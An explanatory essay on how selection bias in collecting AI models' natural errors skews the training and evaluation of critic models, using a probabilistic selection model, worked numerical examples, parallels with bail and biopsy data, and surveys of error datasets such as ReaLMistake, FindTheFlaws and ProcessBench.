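# Selection bias in collecting the natural errors of AI models for critic training

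## How a model's error gets into a critic's training data

A critic model is a language model trained or prompted to find and describe errors in another model's output. Given a question and an answer, it writes a critique of the answer, usually as comments on particular passages. Developers train AI assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they rated highly. This works only as far as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one, and on long programs or specialist questions they often can't. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people judge AI outputs they could not reliably judge unaided. A critic is about the simplest such method, since the rater still decides but sees a list of suspected problems beside the answer. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese,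 Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic trained at OpenAI to review code that ChatGPT had written.

Training a critic takes examples of errors, each described well enough to separate a critique that catches the error from one that misses it. One way to get such examples is to have someone insert a mistake into a sound answer and write down what it was. Because that person knows where the error is, a critic's recall (the share of the errors present that it catches) can be measured by counting. But an inserted error is also somebody's guess about what models get wrong, and McAleese and colleagues list as a limitation of their work that the inserted bugs follow quite a different distribution from the natural ones.

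A natural error is one that a model makes in ordinary generation, not one that someone requested or planted. These are the errors that a critic will encounter in use. When a model makes a mistake at step three of a derivation, the later steps usually build on it and the closing explanation justifies it. If an editor alters step three of a correct derivation without rewriting the rest, the surrounding text still fits the correct version, and a critic could learn to spot that mismatch instead of the mistake. Developers therefore want natural errors too, and models make plenty of them.

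Nobody records a natural error when a model makes it, so it has to be found by a detector, which may be an answer key, a test, a human reviewer or another model. The output has to be checked, the detector has to flag the error, and usually someone has to confirm the flag and describe the problem in a form that training can use. An error missed at any of these stages never reaches the dataset. A dataset of natural errors therefore includes only those that were detected, and whether this matters depends on how evenly the detector catches errors of different kinds.

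### Conspicuous, costly to check, harmful

Errors do not lie on a single scale from easy to hard, and calling them "subtle" tends to conflate at least three separate properties. An error is conspicuous if a competent reader with no particular reason to suspect it would readily notice it. It is difficult to check if, once someone suspects it, determining whether it is an error takes a lot of time, money or expertise. It is harmful to the extent that relying on the output has bad consequences.

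How noticeable an error is, how easy it is to check and how much harm it does can vary separately. In one example from the CriticGPT work, a user asks for a Python function that opens files only inside the directory "/safedir", and the model's function checks whether the requested path begins with that string. The code looks right, and most readers would miss the error. A reader who suspects it, though, can confirm it in a minute by creating a directory called "/safedir_old" and using the function to open a file there. The error could do serious harm, since it lets an attacker read files that the programmer meant to protect. By contrast, a physician may immediately suspect a model's claim about a drug's effect on mortality and still need weeks with the trial literature to settle it. A misspelt heading is easy to notice and check, but it harms hardly anybody.

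Detectors respond to these properties in different proportions. A reviewer reading at ordinary speed catches mostly conspicuous errors. A test suite catches any error its cases exercise, however innocent the code looks, but people write test suites where checking is easy. Harm affects detection only indirectly. People look harder when they think the stakes are high, which helps only if they can tell this from the output. There is no general reason to expect the worst errors to be the easiest to see. In the data of McAleese and colleagues, the inserted bugs were both harder for people to spot and more severe on average than the natural bugs that reviewers had caught. This shows that more severe bugs are not always easier to spot. But because people chose which bugs to insert, it is not evidence about the natural errors that the reviewers missed.

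### The selection model

Suppose someone sorts all the errors that a model makes on some set of tasks into kinds, and writes $x$ for a kind. Let $p(x)$ be the share of all errors that are of kind $x$, and let $e(x)$ be the detection probability, the chance that the detector catches an error of that kind and so lets it into the dataset. Then the share of kind $x$ in the collected dataset is

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e(x)}{c}, \qquad c = \sum_{x'} p(x')\,e(x').$$

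The constant $c$ is the fraction of all errors that the detector catches. The formula applies Bayes' rule to get the probability that a caught error is of a given kind.

Statisticians know this model from positive-unlabelled learning, which studies how to train a classifier when some positive examples are labelled and all other examples are unlabelled. A partly checked set of model outputs is data of this kind, with "contains an error" as the positive class. The detection probability is called the propensity score in that field, and *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) derives the same relation in a lemma, which states that the density of labelled examples equals the density of all positives times $e(x)/c$. The proof assumes that every labelled example is positive, which for errors means that the detector never raises a false alarm. Real detectors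 do raise false alarms, because answer keys contain wrong answers and reviewers misread, and the formula then describes only the genuine errors in the collection.

The collection has the same mix of errors as the model's output if $e(x)$, the chance that an error is collected, is the same for every kind of error that occurs. The positive-unlabelled literature calls this the "selected completely at random" assumption. Elkan and Noto formalised it, but *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) says that real datasets often violate it. The paper replaces it with a weaker assumption, "selected at random", which lets the chance of a label vary with the attributes of the example. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) gives a medical example. Whether a sick person goes to a doctor depends partly on how severe the symptoms are, so a clinic's patients are a skewed sample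 of the sick. Model errors with obvious symptoms are likewise collected first.

Two things follow from the formula that are easy to overlook. The first concerns size. For any two kinds $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \frac{p(a)}{p(b)} \times \frac{e(a)}{e(b)},$$

so if the detector catches conspicuous errors four times as reliably as subtle ones, the dataset overstates conspicuous errors fourfold relative to subtle ones, and it goes on doing so however large it grows. Running the same detector over ten times as many outputs yields ten times as many errors in the same wrong proportions.

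The other consequence is that the collection can be used to estimate only the product $p(x)e(x)$. A kind of error may be rare in the dataset because models rarely make it or because the detector rarely catches it, and counting more carefully will not settle which. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) calls learning with an unknown propensity score ill-defined for a similar reason, because a low chance of being positive and a low chance of being labelled explain any unlabelled example equally well. Someone who knows $e(x)$ from another source can compensate, for instance by weighting each collected error by $1/e(x)$. Otherwise, they need further assumptions.

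### A thousand errors

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a model has made 1,000 errors. Of these, 600 are conspicuous, and the detector catches each with probability 0.8. Another 300 are subtle, and the detector catches each with probability 0.2. It cannot catch the last 100, for example because no answer key covers them or no available reviewer knows the subject. A critic trained on the detected errors then has a recall of 0.9 on conspicuous errors, 0.4 on subtle ones and 0.1 on those the detector cannot catch.

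| Kind of error | Errors made | Detection probability | Collected | Missed | Critic's recall | Critic's catches, collected set | Critic's catches, all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 600 | 0.8 | 480 | 120 | 0.9 | 432 | 540 |
| Subtle | 300 | 0.2 | 60 | 240 | 0.4 | 24 | 120 |
| Beyond the detector | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.1 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 0.54 | 540 | 460 | | 456 | 670 |

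Conspicuous errors make up 60% of the model's errors but 89% of the collection (480 of 540). Subtle errors fall from 30% to 11%, and the last kind is missing. The first harm is that the critic trains on only 60 of the 300 subtle errors that occurred, and on none of the last kind.

The 460 missed errors do a second kind of damage if the developers keep the outputs that contain them. Training a critic also takes correct outputs, since a critic that finds fault with everything is useless, and the natural source of these is whatever the detector passed. Suppose the 1,000 errors are in 1,000 different outputs out of 10,000. The detector passes 9,460 outputs, of which 460 contain an error. The overall contamination rate is just under 5%, which a developer might accept, but the rate is much higher for some kinds of error. Of the 300 outputs with a subtle error, 240 are labeled "correct", so the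 label is wrong 80% of the time. For errors the detector can't catch, it is always wrong. Training on these labels rewards the critic for not reporting such errors, in addition to failing to teach it to find them.

The lemmas behind the selection formula also imply that the chance of an output being flagged equals $e(x)$ times the chance that it contains an error, where $x$ now stands for everything visible in the output. A critic that learns to predict flags perfectly has learned that product. Suppose one output has a 90% chance of containing a subtle error, with $e(x) = 0.2$, and another has a 30% chance of containing a conspicuous one, with $e(x) = 0.8$. The critic scores the first at 0.18 and the second at 0.24, so it sends the human reviewer to the output that is less likely to contain an error.

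The two harms are worth distinguishing because they need different remedies. Developers can avoid the second by discarding everything the detector passed, or by getting their correct examples from a more reliable source, but this does nothing about the first. Adding a batch of subtle errors to the error set helps with the first harm but leaves hundreds of false "correct" labels in place.

Selection bias also distorts the critic's evaluation. The critic catches 456 of the 540 collected errors, a recall of 84%, but only 670 of all 1,000 errors, or 67%. (This assumes that within each kind of error, the critic's chance of catching one doesn't depend on whether the detector caught it.) A developer who holds back part of the collection as a test set will measure the 84% and can't tell that the recall on all errors is lower. The detector missed 214 of the errors that the critic catches. If those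 outputs are labeled correct in the test set, the 214 catches count as false alarms, and the critic's precision looks lower than it is.

The gap between the two recall figures has a neat form. Write $r(x)$ for the critic's recall on kind $x$. Then

$$\text{recall on collected errors} - \text{recall on all errors} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r, e)}{c},$$

where the covariance runs over all the errors made. In the example it is 0.094, and dividing by 0.54 gives the 17 points between 67% and 84%. So a skewed collection doesn't automatically flatter a critic. If the critic's recall were the same on every kind of error, the collected set would measure it correctly despite being badly skewed. If the critic were strong exactly where the detector is weak, the collected set would undersell it. The flattery comes from the critic and the detector sharing their strengths. Since the critic learned its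 trade from the detector's catches, shared strengths are what one would expect, though how strongly this holds in practice is an empirical matter.

This can also reverse a comparison between critics. A second critic might have recalls of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 on the three kinds of error. It would catch 426 of the 540 collected errors, or 79%, compared with the first critic's 84%. But it would catch 73% of all errors, which is more than the first critic catches. A team that chose between the two by their scores on collected errors would reject the better critic.

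Errors grouped together as "subtle" can still differ in how likely they are to be detected. Suppose that of the 300 subtle errors, 100 are fairly subtle, with a detection probability of 0.5, and 200 are very subtle, with a detection probability of 0.05. The detector again collects 60, but 50 of them are fairly subtle. Counting each collected error five times restores the total of 300, but it gives 250 fairly subtle errors and 50 very subtle ones, when the true numbers were 100 and 200. The selection model is therefore only as good as the sorting of errors into kinds, which has to capture whatever the detector responds to.

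### Bail decisions and biopsies

Other fields met this problem well before anyone trained a critic. Machine learning researchers call it selective labels, after *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017), whose main example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to return for trial only if a judge releases the defendant. Anyone who wants to test an algorithm against the judges therefore has outcomes only for the defendants whom the judges chose to release. The problem has persisted as AI systems have improved. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes its core as having to evaluate a new system on data collected under the decision process that the system should improve on. Testing a critic on the errors that unaided reviewers found poses the same problem.

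More data of the same sort doesn't help in the courts either. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, write the decision as $D$, with the true label visible only when $D = 1$. As the sample grows, the error rate measured on labelled cases converges to the error rate given $D = 1$, which in general differs from the error rate on everyone. Adjusting for the features that drove the decision would correct this, but human decision-makers also use information that never enters the dataset. The bin of subtle errors has the same problem, because selection there also depends on something that the analyst's categories leave out. In the bail case, the problem can be partly solved because judges differ. A defendant whom one judge jails might have gone free under another, so where courts assign cases more or less at random, the lenient judges'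 caseloads include outcomes for the kinds of defendants that strict judges jail.

Variation among judges doesn't help with cases that every judge decides the same way. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that standard corrections require every case to have some chance of getting a label, and that selective labels routinely break this requirement. In New Hampshire, for instance, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, so the data may never show what happens when such people are released. These defendants correspond to the 100 errors with $e = 0$. There are no labeled examples of such cases to weight by $1/e(x)$, so a model can only draw conclusions about them by extrapolating from other cases.

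De-Arteaga and colleagues propose a way around this problem that would transfer badly to critic training. Where experts consistently make the same decision, they suggest taking the experts' implied prediction as the true label, because consistency among knowledgeable people is often a sign of correctness. They tried this on referrals to a child-maltreatment hotline, filling in "no placement needed" where call workers would almost certainly have screened the call out, which seems reasonable. If the same rule were applied to model outputs, every kind of error that all reviewers overlook would enter the dataset as a correct answer, the same result that careless collection produces by accident. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave for future work the case where experts agree because they share a misconception. That case is central for critics, because their purpose is to catch what reviewers miss.

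Medical researchers have known about a similar problem for longer, and call it verification bias. Begg and Greenes described a correction for it in 1983. Patients first have a cheap test, such as a scan, and doctors mostly send them for a definitive but invasive one, such as a biopsy, when the scan looks bad. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through a hypothetical screening programme with 500 patients. The scan is abnormal in 100 of them, 75 of those have a biopsy, and 50 turn out to have cancer. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity (the medical word for recall) of 91%.

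But the 40 biopsied patients represent 400 with normal scans. If 5 in 40 had cancer, then around 50 of the 400 probably did, and by the same reasoning so did around 67 of the 100 with abnormal scans. The corrected sensitivity falls to 67 out of 117, or 57%, while the share of healthy patients whom the scan correctly clears rises from 58% to 91%. The uncorrected figures therefore imply far too few missed cancers and far too many false alarms. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes the same general pattern when analysts drop unverified patients. The problem also affects diagnostic AI. Across the studies of thyroid nodules in *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing*, tissue confirmation generally existed only for nodules that surgeons had removed, and models trained and tested on those patients probably look better than they would in ordinary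 practice.

The parallel with critics is closest when a team runs a critic over many outputs and sends mainly the flagged ones to an expert. The critic then corresponds to the scan and the expert's check to the biopsy, and the critic's recall on expert-checked outputs will look very high. The correction used in the medical case is also fragile. In Cronin and Vickers's example, the corrected sensitivity depends on the five cancers that biopsies found in patients with normal scans. It would have been 77% with two such cancers, 87% with one and 100% with none, and any of these lower counts could have arisen largely by chance, depending on who had a biopsy. Cronin and Vickers also re-examined a study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, with no missed cases among the verified patients. They calculated that a single missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

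Missing labels are harder to spot in model outputs than in bail or biopsy data. A court knows which defendants it jailed, and a hospital knows which patients had no biopsy, so both can tell where their data is incomplete. When a reviewer misses an error in a model's output, the record looks the same as it would for a correct answer. Unless developers record who checked what and how thoroughly, they can't tell where errors may have been missed.

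In the cases so far, selection has reduced what a model can learn or inflated its score. It can also teach the model something false. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to read electrocardiograms, using only patients who had undergone catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. Among these patients, the models predicted well who would later have an artery reopened or bypassed, with an AUROC between 0.740 and 0.770. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. Among patients whom doctors had not tested, the same models did worse than guessing at predicting serious cardiac events over the next 30 days, with an AUROC between 0.381 and 0.478. Part of the drop may come from the change of outcome, since untested patients have no catheterisation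 result and the researchers had to use later events as an imperfect substitute. Scores below 0.5 still need explaining, and the researchers propose an explanation.

Some heart disease leaves no trace on the electrocardiogram. Suppose that one patient in ten has such hidden disease, whatever the trace looks like, so that 100 of every 1,000 patients with a normal trace have it. Doctors have little reason to catheterise patients with a normal trace unless they have alarming symptoms, so they test 90 of the 100 with hidden disease but only 90 of the 900 without it. Half of the tested patients with normal traces therefore have hidden disease. Doctors test nearly everyone with an abnormal trace, so the rate among those tested stays at one in ten. A model trained only on tested patients learns that a normal trace goes with hidden disease, although the two are unrelated among patients in general.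 In line with this account, models trained on the types of disease that do show on the trace kept an AUROC of 0.680 to 0.709 among untested patients, while a model trained on unstable angina, which can occur without any change in the trace, fell to 0.310.

A similar bias could affect critics. Reviewers may open a polished, confident answer only when a user has complained about it, and the critic's training data would include the answer but not the complaint. Polish would then correlate with error among the reviewed outputs, and a critic trained on them might learn to treat good writing as a sign of error. Schubert and colleagues worked with heart tracings and simulations, so this remains a conjecture about critics. Still, the possibility means that developers need to know why a reviewer looked at an output, as well as what the reviewer found.

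## Choosing the tasks from which errors are collected

The selection model took the set of tasks as given and asked which of the errors made on them a detector would catch. But somebody chooses those tasks, usually with the detector in mind. Suppose $p(x)$ now describes the errors that a model makes across all its ordinary use, and let $s(x)$ be the chance that an error of kind $x$ falls on a task that the collectors included. The share of kind $x$ in the dataset is then proportional to

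$$p(x)\,s(x)\,e(x),$$

where $e(x)$ is the detection probability on the included tasks. Errors that occur only on excluded tasks have $s(x) = 0$, and a better detector does nothing for them. The two factors also tend to move together, because collectors who want trustworthy labels pick tasks on which they expect detection to go well. They can then report very reliable labels and owe much of that reliability to what they left out.

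### ReaLMistake

*Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) gives detailed reasons for its choice of tasks. Its dataset, ReaLMistake, has 900 responses, 420 from GPT-4 and 480 from Llama 2 70B, both now old models. Experts labelled whether each response contained an error and explained what was wrong. ReaLMistake is a test set for error detectors, but anyone collecting training data for a critic faces the same choices.

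Kamoi and colleagues first picked four criteria that people can apply without much disagreement: whether the reasoning is valid, whether the response meets the stated requirements, whether it is faithful to the supplied text, and whether it is factually correct. They then designed three tasks that reviewers could judge by those criteria alone. In the first, the model writes and solves a maths word problem that meets two to four requirements, such as including a particular number. In the second, it checks each piece of information in a claim against supplied evidence. In the third, it answers a factual question or recognises that the question has no answer. GPT-4 had planted small factual mistakes in some of these questions, but a model's failure to notice one is still a natural error.

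The dataset excludes subjective tasks because nobody can score an error detector when people disagree about whether there is an error. In summarisation, for example, readers differ over whether a summary picks out the important content. This exclusion removes errors of relevance and emphasis, including summaries that are accurate in every sentence but omit the main finding. The dataset also excludes tasks that need expert knowledge, because the annotators and later users would have struggled to analyse the errors. The remaining tasks need only high-school mathematics and facts from Wikipedia, so the dataset has no errors that only a specialist could recognise, which are among the errors people most want critics to catch. It excludes very long inputs because they too would have made errors hard to analyse. The average input runs from about 120 to 520 tokens (a token is a word or part of one),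 which is too short to contain a contradiction between page 3 and page 40 of a document.

Fourteen faculty members and graduate students spent about 90 hours on the labels, or six minutes a response, and a second person verified each label. They removed only 3.8% of cases, for subjectivity or for errors outside the four criteria. This low rate is a sign of good task design, as Kamoi and colleagues say, but it's a poor measure of how much the dataset leaves out, because the task design had already excluded nearly everything that was left out. Similarly, experts reached an average F1 of 95.7 out of 100 on a sample of the responses (F1 combines recall and precision), but this is little evidence of how well they would agree on legal advice or a literature review.

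Objective errors can still be hard to notice. GPT-4 caught only about 7% of its own errors on the fact-checking task, and even the experts caught only 82% of the errors in its word problems. So a dataset that excludes subjective tasks can still include subtle errors. It loses the errors that are expensive to check or that people judge differently.

### FindTheFlaws

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, went after the expert questions that Kamoi and colleagues had avoided. Their five datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, a constructed language with a formal grammar, along with a little law. Only some of the flaws are natural:

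- Adversarial MedQA has GPT-4's own answers to 319 medical exam questions, each reviewed by two clinicians. The errors are natural but adversarially selected, since Recchia and colleagues chose the questions so that 80% of the answers were wrong according to the answer key. They also dropped questions with images and questions whose answers appeared on the first page of a Google search.
- CELS has 452 arguments about surgery, Lojban, contract law and evidence law. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each had to argue for both answers to every two-choice question, so half of the arguments defend the worse answer. Nobody told the models which mistakes to make, but the prompt made some mistake hard to avoid. These errors fall somewhere between natural and inserted.
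- Modified TheoremQA has inserted errors. GPT-4 corrupted expert solutions to 95 questions, mostly in mathematics and related fields, and the researchers reviewed the results.
- GPQA Diamond Plus, the science set, also has inserted errors. GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions and experts reworked most of them so that they would fool a non-expert.
- Python650 combines insertion with adversarial selection. GPT-4 put a subtle bug into working code, tests confirmed the bug, and the researchers kept 325 programs whose bugs GPT-4 then failed to notice.

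In FindTheFlaws, the more natural errors come from medicine, law and Lojban, while the flawed solutions in mathematics, science and code contain planted errors. A developer who wants natural errors therefore gets a different mix of subjects than the list of five datasets suggests.

Recchia and colleagues focus on errors serious enough to make the final conclusion wrong, because those matter most for scalable oversight. That's reasonable, but it gives little weight to bad reasoning that reaches the right conclusion. CELS is an exception, since its reviewers marked every sentence, including those in arguments for the right answer. In Python650, annotators found problems in 323 of the 648 GPT-4 explanations that gave the right verdict on a program. The 2025 analysis mostly set these explanations aside as unreliable. In a later version, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) added a separate test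 made of explanations that reach the right verdict but misidentify the error. Errors are also common when AI research agents get the right answer; *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found them in 36.9% of such runs.

### Beyond mathematics and code

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for example by searching the web or running code. Wang and colleagues collected 2,790 agent runs on 465 research questions. Two models proposed possible errors in each run, and two experts then accepted, revised or added to the proposals. The team found errors in 1,890 runs but kept only 1,000 for their benchmark, TELBench, partly because they required errors to be verifiable from the run's log. An error where the agent misreads a page it has quoted would meet this requirement, but one where it accurately repeats a false page probably wouldn't.

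Other agent collections have narrower filters. *ReCast* (2026) covers 1,496 runs that failed an answer check, so it has no errors from successful runs. Three models voted on which step caused each failure, and people reviewed the 384 runs that the vote didn't settle. In *TRAIL* (2025), four annotators with experience in software engineering and log debugging found 841 errors, of which 42% were formatting errors or failures to follow instructions. It's unclear from the count whether agents make those mistakes most often or people who debug logs are best at finding them. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), which covers AI systems that carry out scientific research, relies on models as judges and leaves an expert check for later.

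The large collections of errors in scientific papers consist mostly of inserted errors. Models inserted more than 13,000 for *FLAWS* (2025), and *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) warns that its own list of error types may not match those that occur naturally. Collections of natural errors in model-written science are smaller. For *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), the developers checked papers their system wrote against its code and results, but didn't judge whether the research was worth publishing.

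Planting errors reveals what readers miss. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran several AI reviewers on them. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information. To notice an omission, a reviewer has to know what should have been there. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* found that ten physicians who gave feedback on AI summaries of patient records reported missing or confusing information more often than invented information.

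Medical collections often use tasks where the reviewer can compare the model's text with a source. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* had reviewers compare summaries of 100 visits with the physician's original note. This comparison makes labelling feasible, but it can't expose a mistake that was already in the note. Screening that takes less effort narrows the range of collected errors further. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* looked for errors among discharge instructions that shared little wording with a reference text. One error in the chart-review study changed a patient's heart-valve disease from "moderate" to "severe". That mistake is dangerous, but it would barely change a score based on shared wording.

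Errors collected from an expert domain can be mostly the ones that are easiest to check. The best-known collection in law, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in legal filings. These are typically fake citations, according to his description as quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, although the list also includes misrepresentations of real cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the count at about 712, and Vaquill, a legal software company, reported 2,184 in October 2026. A court can look up a citation in minutes, but a plausible but bad argument may lose the case without anybody recording an AI error. Researchers can cover more of the domain by reading model outputs directly. For *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026), five law students labelled errors in 480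 model answers about Vietnamese law.

Model errors have been collected even in fiction. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) had 18 professional writers make 8,035 edits to 1,057 model-written paragraphs. *Beemo* (2024) contains expert edits to model text more generally, but its editors could skip responses that needed no changes or very heavy ones, so the dataset may leave out the worst outputs as well as the best.

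| Dataset | Domain | Source of labels | What detected the errors | What the collectors left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReaLMistake, Kamoi and colleagues | Word problems, fact checking, factual questions | Experts, with a second check | Experts reading responses | Subjective tasks, expert knowledge, very long inputs |
| Adversarial MedQA, Recchia and colleagues | Medicine | Answer key and two clinicians | Answer key, then clinicians | Images, easily searched answers; 97 disputed questions left out of scoring |
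| CELS, Recchia and colleagues | Surgery, law, Lojban | Two or three experts per sentence | Experts reading sentences | Sentences on which experts split, when scoring critics |
| *TRAIL* | Agents: general tasks and software | Four annotators | Annotators reading logs | Tasks outside two existing benchmarks |
| TELBench, Wang and colleagues | Agents: web research | Two experts per run | Models, then experts | Errors that the log can't confirm |
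| *ReCast* | Agents | Three models, people for split votes | Answer check | Runs with the right answer |
| *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* | Model-written papers | The system's developers | Comparison with code and results | Judgements of scientific worth |
| Hallucination cases, Charlotin | Court filings | Court decisions | Courts | Errors that no decision mentions |
| *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* | Vietnamese law | Two law students per answer | Students reading answers | Nothing for disagreement, which a group session settled |
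| LAMP, Chakrabarty and colleagues | Fiction and creative non-fiction | 18 writers | Writers editing text | Flaw types named by fewer than four of eight writers |

By late 2026, natural errors come from more subjects than mathematics and code, but the quantities are still lopsided. Wang and colleagues compare TELBench with six earlier benchmarks, including ProcessBench, which covers steps in mathematical solutions. The four that cover written reasoning have 13,718 items in total, and the two that cover agents have 1,148. These totals are only a rough guide, since they count benchmark items and not natural errors. Across subjects, collection still seems skewed towards tasks where the output can be checked against something, such as a reference answer, a source document or a citation index.

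### Are agreed labels impossible or just expensive?

The argument for using verifiable tasks is that the data are noisy without agreed labels. If reviewers call the same sentence right one day and wrong the next, a critic learns their inconsistency, and nobody can tell whether an "error" it missed was really an error. This is a good argument against treating subjective labels as objective, but a weaker one for leaving out whole domains, because disagreement between reviewers has several causes, and more work can remove some of them.

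CELS offers a test because independent experts reviewed every sentence. Among the sentences that at least one expert objected to, the experts split on 22% for Lojban, 30% for contract law, 39% for evidence law and 44% for surgery. (The law figures aren't strictly comparable with the others, because law had three reviewers per sentence and the other fields had two.) Experts disagreed more about surgery than about law, and there was plenty of disagreement even about Lojban, although software can parse its grammar. One Lojban reviewer rejected both answers to 18 of the 48 questions, and the other replied that Lojban speakers disagree about the rule in question.

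Some of this disagreement probably arises because one reviewer noticed an error and the other didn't. Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of conspicuous errors and 20% of subtle ones, like the invented detector from earlier, and that they work independently and raise no false alarms. If a label requires both to object, they label 384 of 600 conspicuous errors (64%) and 12 of 300 subtle ones (4%). The ratio of conspicuous to subtle errors is then 16 times the true ratio, compared with four times for a single reviewer. The two split on another 192 conspicuous errors and 96 subtle ones, so a team that excludes split cases as ambiguous would discard eight times as many subtle errors as it keeps. Real split cases also include false alarms, but a third expert could sort out many of them.

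Whether a question counts as reliable may also depend partly on how hard the reviewers looked. Partway through the work on Adversarial MedQA, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model did badly on these questions. One clinician, who reviewed the whole set, then agreed with the model less often (58% of the time, down from 69%) and with the answer key more often. The share of questions that counted as reliable rose from 63% to 75%. This isn't a clean experiment, because the later questions were different and the other clinicians showed no significant change.

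Many domains seem to be excluded mainly for lack of a budget for expert checking. Checking took six minutes per response for ReaLMistake. Clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each medical question, and the seven experts behind TELBench spent over 300 hours each, which comes to at least 45 minutes of expert time per run. With that much time, people can check long documents, legal citations and many specialist claims. Engineering is another of these domains. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues, 2026) lists solver software as the means of checking engineering designs, but notes that such solvers can be slow and fragile.

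In other cases, experts could agree if the label specified a standard. For 97 of the 319 medical questions, neither clinician chose the official answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been hard, the answer key may have been wrong, or British practice may differ from the American practice on which the exam is based. More money would help with the first two problems. The third requires a label such as "wrong under American guidelines", and legal labels likewise need to specify a jurisdiction. Even then, unsettled questions of law may have no agreed answer.

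That leaves judgements that checking can't settle, such as what a summary should emphasise or whether a paragraph of fiction works. Experts still largely agree on the kinds of flaws to look for. Chakrabarty and colleagues had eight writers name flaws in their own words, then merged the resulting 50 labels into seven categories, such as cliché and purple prose. Writers later chose "Other" for only 10 of the 8,035 edits. But writers who agree that clichés are bad may still disagree about whether a given phrase is one. For ambiguous errors, Kamoi and colleagues suggest averaging the judgements of several annotators instead of forcing a yes or no. They note that this costs more, that the annotators would have to represent people in general, and that it's unclear how to score a detector's yes-or-no verdict against a divided panel.

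## Collecting errors with answer keys and tests

Collectors who keep to tasks with checkable results can detect errors automatically. A program checks each model output against something people wrote beforehand, such as an answer or a set of tests, so each additional output takes little work to check. In the selection model, the detection probability is close to 1 for errors that change what the program checks and 0 for all other errors, however serious.

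### Final answers

To collect errors with an answer key, a developer has a model solve a problem, compares its final answer with the stored one, and adds the solution to the error set if the two don't match. Because this method checks only the final answer, it can't detect process errors that leave the answer correct, such as two mistakes that cancel or a lucky guess at a number the model couldn't derive. A mismatch also doesn't show where the solution went wrong, and a critic's training data has to include that location.

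*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often solutions with right final answers contain process errors. The problems came from four existing test sets: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both olympiad-level). Twelve open models from the Qwen and LLaMA families wrote the solutions. The team kept 200 solutions with right final answers and 200 with wrong ones for GSM8K, and 500 of each for the other three sets, for a total of 3,400.

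Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics then looked for the earliest wrong step in each solution. They didn't have to solve the problems, but they hesitated when they were unsure what a correct approach looked like, so the team gave them reference solutions. Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined, until three had given the same verdict. If no three of the five agreed, the team discarded the solution. It discarded about 30% of the solutions in total.

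Among the solutions with correct final answers, the annotators found a process error in 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. Checking final answers against an answer key misses all of these errors, so a developer who used the passing solutions as examples of correct work would mislabel more than half of them on Omni-MATH.

The discard rule may have made these rates too low. Annotators who think a solution is sound only have to agree on that, but annotators who see an error also have to name the same step. Among the Omni-MATH solutions that were kept, the first three annotators agreed on 80.1% of the sound ones but only 47.8% of the flawed ones. The discarded solutions were therefore probably flawed more often than those that were kept. However, Zheng and colleagues counted a missing justification as an error if it affected the solution's validity,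 and a more lenient standard would give lower rates.

### The share of flawed solutions that a key misses

Suppose a model reaches the right final answer on a share $a$ of problems, and a share $q$ of those right-answer solutions contains a process error. Suppose also that every wrong answer comes from some error in the solution. Flawed solutions then make up $aq + (1 - a)$ of the total, and the key catches only the $1 - a$ with wrong answers. The share it misses is

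$$m = \frac{aq}{aq + 1 - a}.$$

The second assumption holds well in ProcessBench, where the annotators found nothing wrong in fewer than 1% of cases with a wrong final answer. With the ProcessBench values of $q$, the formula gives these missed shares:

| Problem set | Process errors among right answers ($q$) | Missed at 50% accuracy | Missed at 70% | Missed at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% | 3% | 8% | 24% |
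| MATH | 18.8% | 16% | 30% | 63% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 24% | 43% | 74% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% | 34% | 55% | 82% |

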